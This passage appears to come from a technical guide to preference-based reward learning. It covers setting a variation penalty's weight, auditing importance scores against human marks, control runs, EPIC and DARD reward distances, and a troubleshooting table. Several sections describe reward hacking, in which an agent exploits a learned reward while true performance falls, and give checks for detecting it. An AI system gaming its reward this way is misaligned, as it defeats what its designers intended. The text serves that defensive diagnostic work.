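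PBRR's repaired rewards were more reliable, but not in every task. When the researchers trained new agents on them for longer than the agents used in the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. They recommend training a new agent for the same number of steps as the agents used in the repair, which means that a repaired reward is reliable only for roughly that amount of optimisation.

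## Setting the penalty and checking the result

A low preference loss cannot show whether a variation penalty has worked. In the three-room flat, the reward model that sent the robot to the window fitted the owner's label as well as the one that sent it to the kitchen. Anyone adding a penalty needs other evidence, some of which must be collected before training. Anyone reviewing another team's penalty can ask for the same evidence.

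### Before training

To specify where the reward should be flat, the designer lists pairs of states that should earn the same reward. For the household robot, these might be the hall and the window, or the passage with its screen bright and with its screen dark. The designer also lists pairs whose rewards must differ, such as the alcove with the vase whole and with the vase broken. After training, the designer computes the reward difference for every pair.

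If the reward model works from images, the designer can list alterations that should leave the reward unchanged, such as mirroring the image. Koussios and colleagues recommend this over using distances between states when the underlying state is unavailable or mostly noise.

A person should write the list, because a program's labels can fail to reflect what people care about. Kim and colleagues show a pair of AntMaze segments in which the program rated the robot nearer the goal higher, although that robot had flipped over. The human labeller preferred the other robot.

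The next step is to test the importance scores against human judgement. The people who supply the preferences should mark the steps that decided their choice in about fifty segments, including some failures. *Tell me why* (2024) collects such marks along with each preference, as a 0 or 1 for every step. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also asks for the reasons behind a preference, and both clips in a pair have the same start, goal and obstacles. Reasons are useful when marks and scores disagree, since they show what the person thought was important.

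People should mark which moments matter before they see the model's scores, because a viewer who can see which moments the model favours may easily find a justification for them. This may have affected Kim and colleagues, who judged their learned weights to be well aligned with human intent from videos in which a coloured border showed the weight of each frame.

Agreement can be measured separately in each segment as the probability that a randomly chosen marked step has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, counting a tie as half. This is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is 0.5 on average when scores are unrelated to the marks and 1 when every marked step scores higher than every unmarked one.

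For example, a person might mark steps 2 and 4 in the four-step segment with importance scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Step 2 scores higher than both unmarked steps, while step 4 ties with step 1 and scores lower than step 3. The AUC is therefore 2.5/4, or 0.625.

If the AUC varies between segments with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging it over fifty segments gives a standard error of 0.028, which is small enough to tell 0.6 from 0.5. Treating individual steps as independent would exaggerate the precision, because neighbouring steps usually have the same mark.

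Two comparisons help to interpret the average. The first measures how well people agree with each other, by having a second person mark the same segments and scoring those marks against the first person's in the same way. The second uses the step number as the score. If people mostly mark the end of a segment, where the robot reaches its goal, any score that rises with time will agree with them, so a forward model should at least beat the step number.

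If the agreement is close to chance, it is better to leave the importance scores out or replace them with human marks. *Tell me why* trains the reward model so that the steps with the most influence on its output match the steps people marked. It slightly softens the 0s and 1s that encode the marks, in case the marks are wrong.

An importance estimator can match human labels well on average and still give a very low score to a step that matters. Reviewers should therefore look at every step that people marked as important and the estimator scored near the bottom, because an importance-weighted penalty would flatten the reward at those steps. The test set should also include staged examples of rare events, such as a broken vase, that ordinary segments would miss.

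### Choosing λ

Verma and Metcalf set λ to 1,000 for MetaWorld and to 5 for the DeepMind Control Suite. The effect of λ depends on the size of the rewards, so neither value is a safe default for another task.

Verma and Metcalf's penalty is a mean squared error, so multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the penalty by 100. Suppose a 50-step segment has a return of 1, and each reward differs from its target by 0.02, the size of the average reward. The penalty is then 0.0004, or 0.4 after weighting by λ = 1,000 and 0.002 after weighting by λ = 5. If the return is 20 and the errors grow in proportion, the penalty is 0.16, and the weighted values are 160 and 0.8. If λ = 5 in the control suite and λ = 1,000 in MetaWorld both put the penalty on the same scale as the preference loss, as Verma and Metcalf intended, the typical errors in the control suite were about 14 times (√200) those in MetaWorld.

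The right λ also depends on segment length. Spreading the same return over twice as many steps halves the rewards and their errors, so the penalty falls to a quarter and λ has to be four times as large. It also matters whether the code averages the squared errors over the steps or sums them. For 50 steps, λ = 1,000 with an average is equivalent to λ = 20 with a sum.

To find a starting value for λ, we train the reward model without the penalty and record the preference loss and the penalty on the same batches. An untrained model usually predicts similar returns for every segment, so its preference loss is close to 0.693, the chance level. Its penalty can be close to 0 because its rewards are small, and a λ chosen then would be far too large later in training.

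A sweep over λ can start with values that make the weighted penalty between 0.1 and 1 times the preference loss, measured once that loss has clearly fallen, for example to 0.4. This range is a rule of thumb, not an experimental result.

Equal losses can still have unequal effects on training, so compare the gradients as well. The table below is for two 50-step segments with λ = 1,000, a penalty averaged over all 100 steps and fixed targets. It gives the length of each gradient with respect to the 100 rewards:

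| Preference loss | Weighted penalty | Length of preference gradient | Length of weighted penalty gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The preference gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to the preference loss, but the penalty gradient shrinks only with the square root of the penalty. A λ that balances the two early in training can therefore let the penalty dominate later. Computing the two gradients separately with respect to the network's weights, and recording the ratio of their lengths throughout training, shows whether this happens in a real network.

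The angle between the gradients is also informative, but only before training converges. If they point in nearly opposite directions while the preference loss is still high, the penalty is undoing what the model learns from the labels. Once the combined loss reaches a minimum, the gradients always have equal lengths and opposite directions, whether or not λ is well chosen.

### When to start and how often to refresh

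The scores are of little use until the forward model has had some training. Verma and Metcalf trained theirs on data from the agent's exploration before the first labels arrived.

Before the penalty is switched on, the forward model should predict new transitions better than a baseline that assumes nothing changes. In simulations with short time steps, that baseline is already accurate, so a low prediction error alone is weak evidence that the model has learned the dynamics. The penalty weight λ should then rise from zero to its full value over the first few rounds of labels. Zhang and Kashima also increased theirs gradually.

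Verma and Metcalf's loss averages over the labelled pairs, so a constant λ gives the penalty the same weight relative to the average preference loss with 100 labels as with 10,000, the smallest and largest totals in their experiments. If the penalty is meant to compensate for missing labels, it makes sense to reduce λ as labels accumulate, for example by halving it each time their number doubles. Repeating the sweep at the final number of labels would show whether the penalty still helps.

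Verma and Metcalf made their updates every 2,000 steps. New labels arrived less often, every 5,000 steps in MetaWorld and every 20,000 or 30,000 in the control suite, so the scores were always fairly recent when the reward model trained on a new batch.

One check is to rescore the fifty audited segments after each update and compute the rank correlation between their new and previous scores. If the correlation is low, the reward model's targets are changing while it is being trained on them. Updating less often or averaging the scores from the last few versions would make the targets steadier.

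Verma and Metcalf froze the encoder after exploration, so it needs to be checked separately. If the agent never opened a drawer during exploration, the encoder may represent an open drawer badly. It helps to track the encoder's reconstruction error on recent observations and, if the error rises, to retrain the encoder together with the forward model.

### Gradients through the targets

Hindsight PRIOR's published equation leaves open whether the gradient passes through the targets. For the four-step example, with rewards of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the gradients of the unweighted penalty are:

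| Targets | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed during each update | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient passes through | 0.32 | −0.13 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

With fixed targets, updating the four rewards moves reward from steps 1 and 3 to step 2 and leaves the return at 1. If the gradient passes through the targets, the update also lowers the return, which the labels are supposed to determine. Fixed targets are therefore the better default, although in a network the return may still shift a little because the steps share weights.

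Before copying λ from Verma and Metcalf, a reader can check their released code for an operation that holds the targets constant, such as PyTorch's detach. Another test is to pass the four-step example to the loss function and see whether the gradients sum to 0 or 0.48.

The importance scores in each segment should also sum to 1. If they sum to 0.8, the targets sum to 80% of the return, and every update shrinks the return, even with fixed targets. Ielanskyi and colleagues note that several variants of GRPO, an algorithm for training reasoning models, use redistribution weights that break this condition and so change the optimal policy.

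### Control runs

Four kinds of control run help to identify the source of any improvement:

| Control | If it does as well as the full method | If it does clearly worse |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | The penalty brings no benefit | The penalty helps, for whatever reason |
| Uniform importance | Smoothing within segments is enough | Unequal targets help |
| Shuffled importance | The gain does not depend on which states get high scores | The match between scores and states matters |
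| Other values of λ | The result does not depend on careful tuning | The advantage may be hard to reproduce on a new task |

Verma and Metcalf ran the uniform control but not the shuffled one. The shuffled control requires rearranging the scores once in each segment and keeping that order, because drawing a new order at every update would make the targets average out to uniform ones.

Shuffling also breaks up runs of similar scores, and those runs may help by themselves. A further control can keep the runs by shifting all the scores by the same random number of steps, wrapping the last ones round to the beginning. This requires a forward model that scores each segment first, since the shift applies to the finished scores.

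Every control should use the same labels where possible, but λ should be tuned separately for each, because the same λ can apply a much weaker penalty in the uniform run, about a quarter as strong in the four-step example.

Comparing methods on only a few runs can mislead. Suppose the final score varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. With five seeds per method, the difference between two methods' mean scores has a standard error of 0.063, so an advantage of 0.1 could easily be chance. With 16 seeds per method, the standard error falls to 0.035.

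A sweep over values of λ a factor of ten apart finds the upper limit on λ only if it continues until the preference loss rises towards 0.693. Any value that makes the loss on held-out comparisons clearly worse than with no penalty can be discarded, and the rest can be compared by how well the agents behave. The seeds used to report the result should differ from those used to choose λ, because the best of several noisy runs tends to look better than it is.

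### Checks on the reward

Held-out preference accuracy is the share of unused comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly. The held-out comparisons should share no segments with the training set, since a segment that appears in both makes the test too easy. They should also include recent behaviour, because a model can rank early, clumsy attempts well and fail on skilled ones. With 200 comparisons and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so a two-point drop could be chance. A ten-point drop suggests that the penalty is preventing the model from fitting the labels.

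The spread of the reward shows whether the penalty acts in the right places. Compute the standard deviation of the reward over the steps that people marked as important, and again over the unmarked ones. Three invented results show how to interpret them:

| Reward model | Spread at marked steps | Spread at unmarked steps | Ratio of unmarked to marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
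| Penalty works as intended | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Penalty shrinks everything | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

The human marks are a better basis for this split than the estimator's scores. The penalty trains the reward to follow those scores, so splitting by them could make even a bad estimator look successful. For tasks with positions in space, a map of the reward is also useful. The videos that accompany *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* include heat maps made by moving the agent around the scene and computing the reward at each place. Such a map would show a false bump at the window even if the agent had not yet found it.

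If a target reward exists, we can check the learned reward by computing its EPIC distance to the target. This calculation includes impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, and the learned reward for those moves is likely to be arbitrary.

The dynamics-aware reward distance, or DARD, avoids most of these moves by drawing next states from a transition model. It replaces each reward R by

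C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where A is a random action, S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. If someone adds potential shaping γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the expectation changes by Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), which cancels it exactly. The correlation between the two transformed rewards then gives the distance, by the same formula as in EPIC. The last term can still involve a slightly unrealistic move, because S″ follows s′ and not S′, but it is much closer to a possible one than a random pair of states would be.

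*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* tested both distances on Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target. One reward model learned from reward values at each step, the other from comparisons of segments:

| Learned from | EPIC, random actions | EPIC, expert actions | DARD, random actions | DARD, expert actions | Agent's target return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward values | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.184 | 82.3 |
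| Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.064 | 0.251 | 32.8 |

EPIC placed the comparison-based model slightly closer to the target reward, although the agent trained on that model did far worse. DARD ranked the two models correctly with both sets of test transitions.

These figures use the simulator as the transition model. With a learned transition model, the comparison-based model's distance under expert actions fell from 0.251 to 0.210, because small errors in the predicted states affected the rewards. The transition model therefore has to be accurate. Training a separate one is safer than reusing the forward model that supplied the importance scores, because with reuse the same mistakes could affect both the penalty and the check.

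DARD also has a weakness that matters particularly for variation penalties. It compares each transition with others close to it, so when they all earn almost the same reward, it mostly measures noise. Suppose the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.001 and the model's independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.01. The correlation is then about 0.1 and the DARD distance 0.67, even if the learned reward is accurate for transitions farther apart. A successful penalty can create this situation, which is a reason to report EPIC distance and the agent's target return alongside DARD. DARD is also unsuitable if the environment's dynamics will change after training, because it ignores impossible moves.

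Without a target reward, the same distances can be measured between reward models trained with different seeds. Large distances show that the labels and the penalty still leave the reward poorly determined, but small distances do not show that the learned reward is right.

### Checks on the agent

Reward hacking is likely if the learned return keeps rising while the target return falls. Plotting both returns throughout training, and continuing for longer than the planned run, helps to detect this. It also helps to compare agents after equal gains in learned return, measured relative to the initial spread, as well as after equal numbers of steps.

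Outside the laboratory, human judgments can replace the target return. If the agent is saved at regular intervals, people can compare an older version with a newer one without being told which is which. With 40 comparisons, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so if people prefer the older version 70% of the time, the agent has probably got worse.

The next step is to find where the agent earns its reward. We can divide the states into groups and, for each group, multiply the number of steps the agent spends there by the average reward. In the three-room flat, the bumpy model's whole predicted return comes from the window, but the flat model's whole predicted return also comes from one place, the kitchen, so a concentrated return does not by itself prove reward hacking.

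One check is to show people clips from the groups that contribute most and ask whether they want the agent to spend its time there. If they don't, adding comparisons between those clips and ordinary behaviour to the training labels can correct an error that no choice of λ would fix.

### Symptoms and remedies

Check the likely cause before changing λ, because several of these faults can look the same in a plot of returns.

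| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Preference loss stays near 0.693 and rewards barely vary | λ is too large, or it reached full strength too early | Divide λ by ten and raise it gradually |
| The penalty has no visible effect | λ is too small for the reward scale | Compare the gradients, then raise λ |
| Rewards shrink equally at marked and unmarked steps | Importance scores are almost uniform | Rescale the scores and repeat the human audit |
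| Predicted returns shrink although the labels have not changed | Gradients pass through the targets, or importance scores sum to less than 1 | Fix the targets during each update and normalise the scores |
| Performance drops after each forward-model update | Importance scores change too much | Update less often or average several versions |
| Shuffled scores work as well as real ones | The gain does not come from state importance | Use a simpler penalty or a better estimator |
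| The agent lingers where people see no value | A false bump has a high importance score, or no label covers it | Correct the score and add comparisons that include the place |
| The agent causes damage it used to avoid | Smoothing has weakened a justified penalty | Exclude the harmful state from smoothing and label examples of the damage |
| Learned return rises while target return falls | The agent is exploiting the reward model | Return to an earlier agent and label recent behaviour |
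| DARD is high but the agent does well | Neighbouring rewards are nearly equal, so noise dominates | Rely more on EPIC distance and target return |
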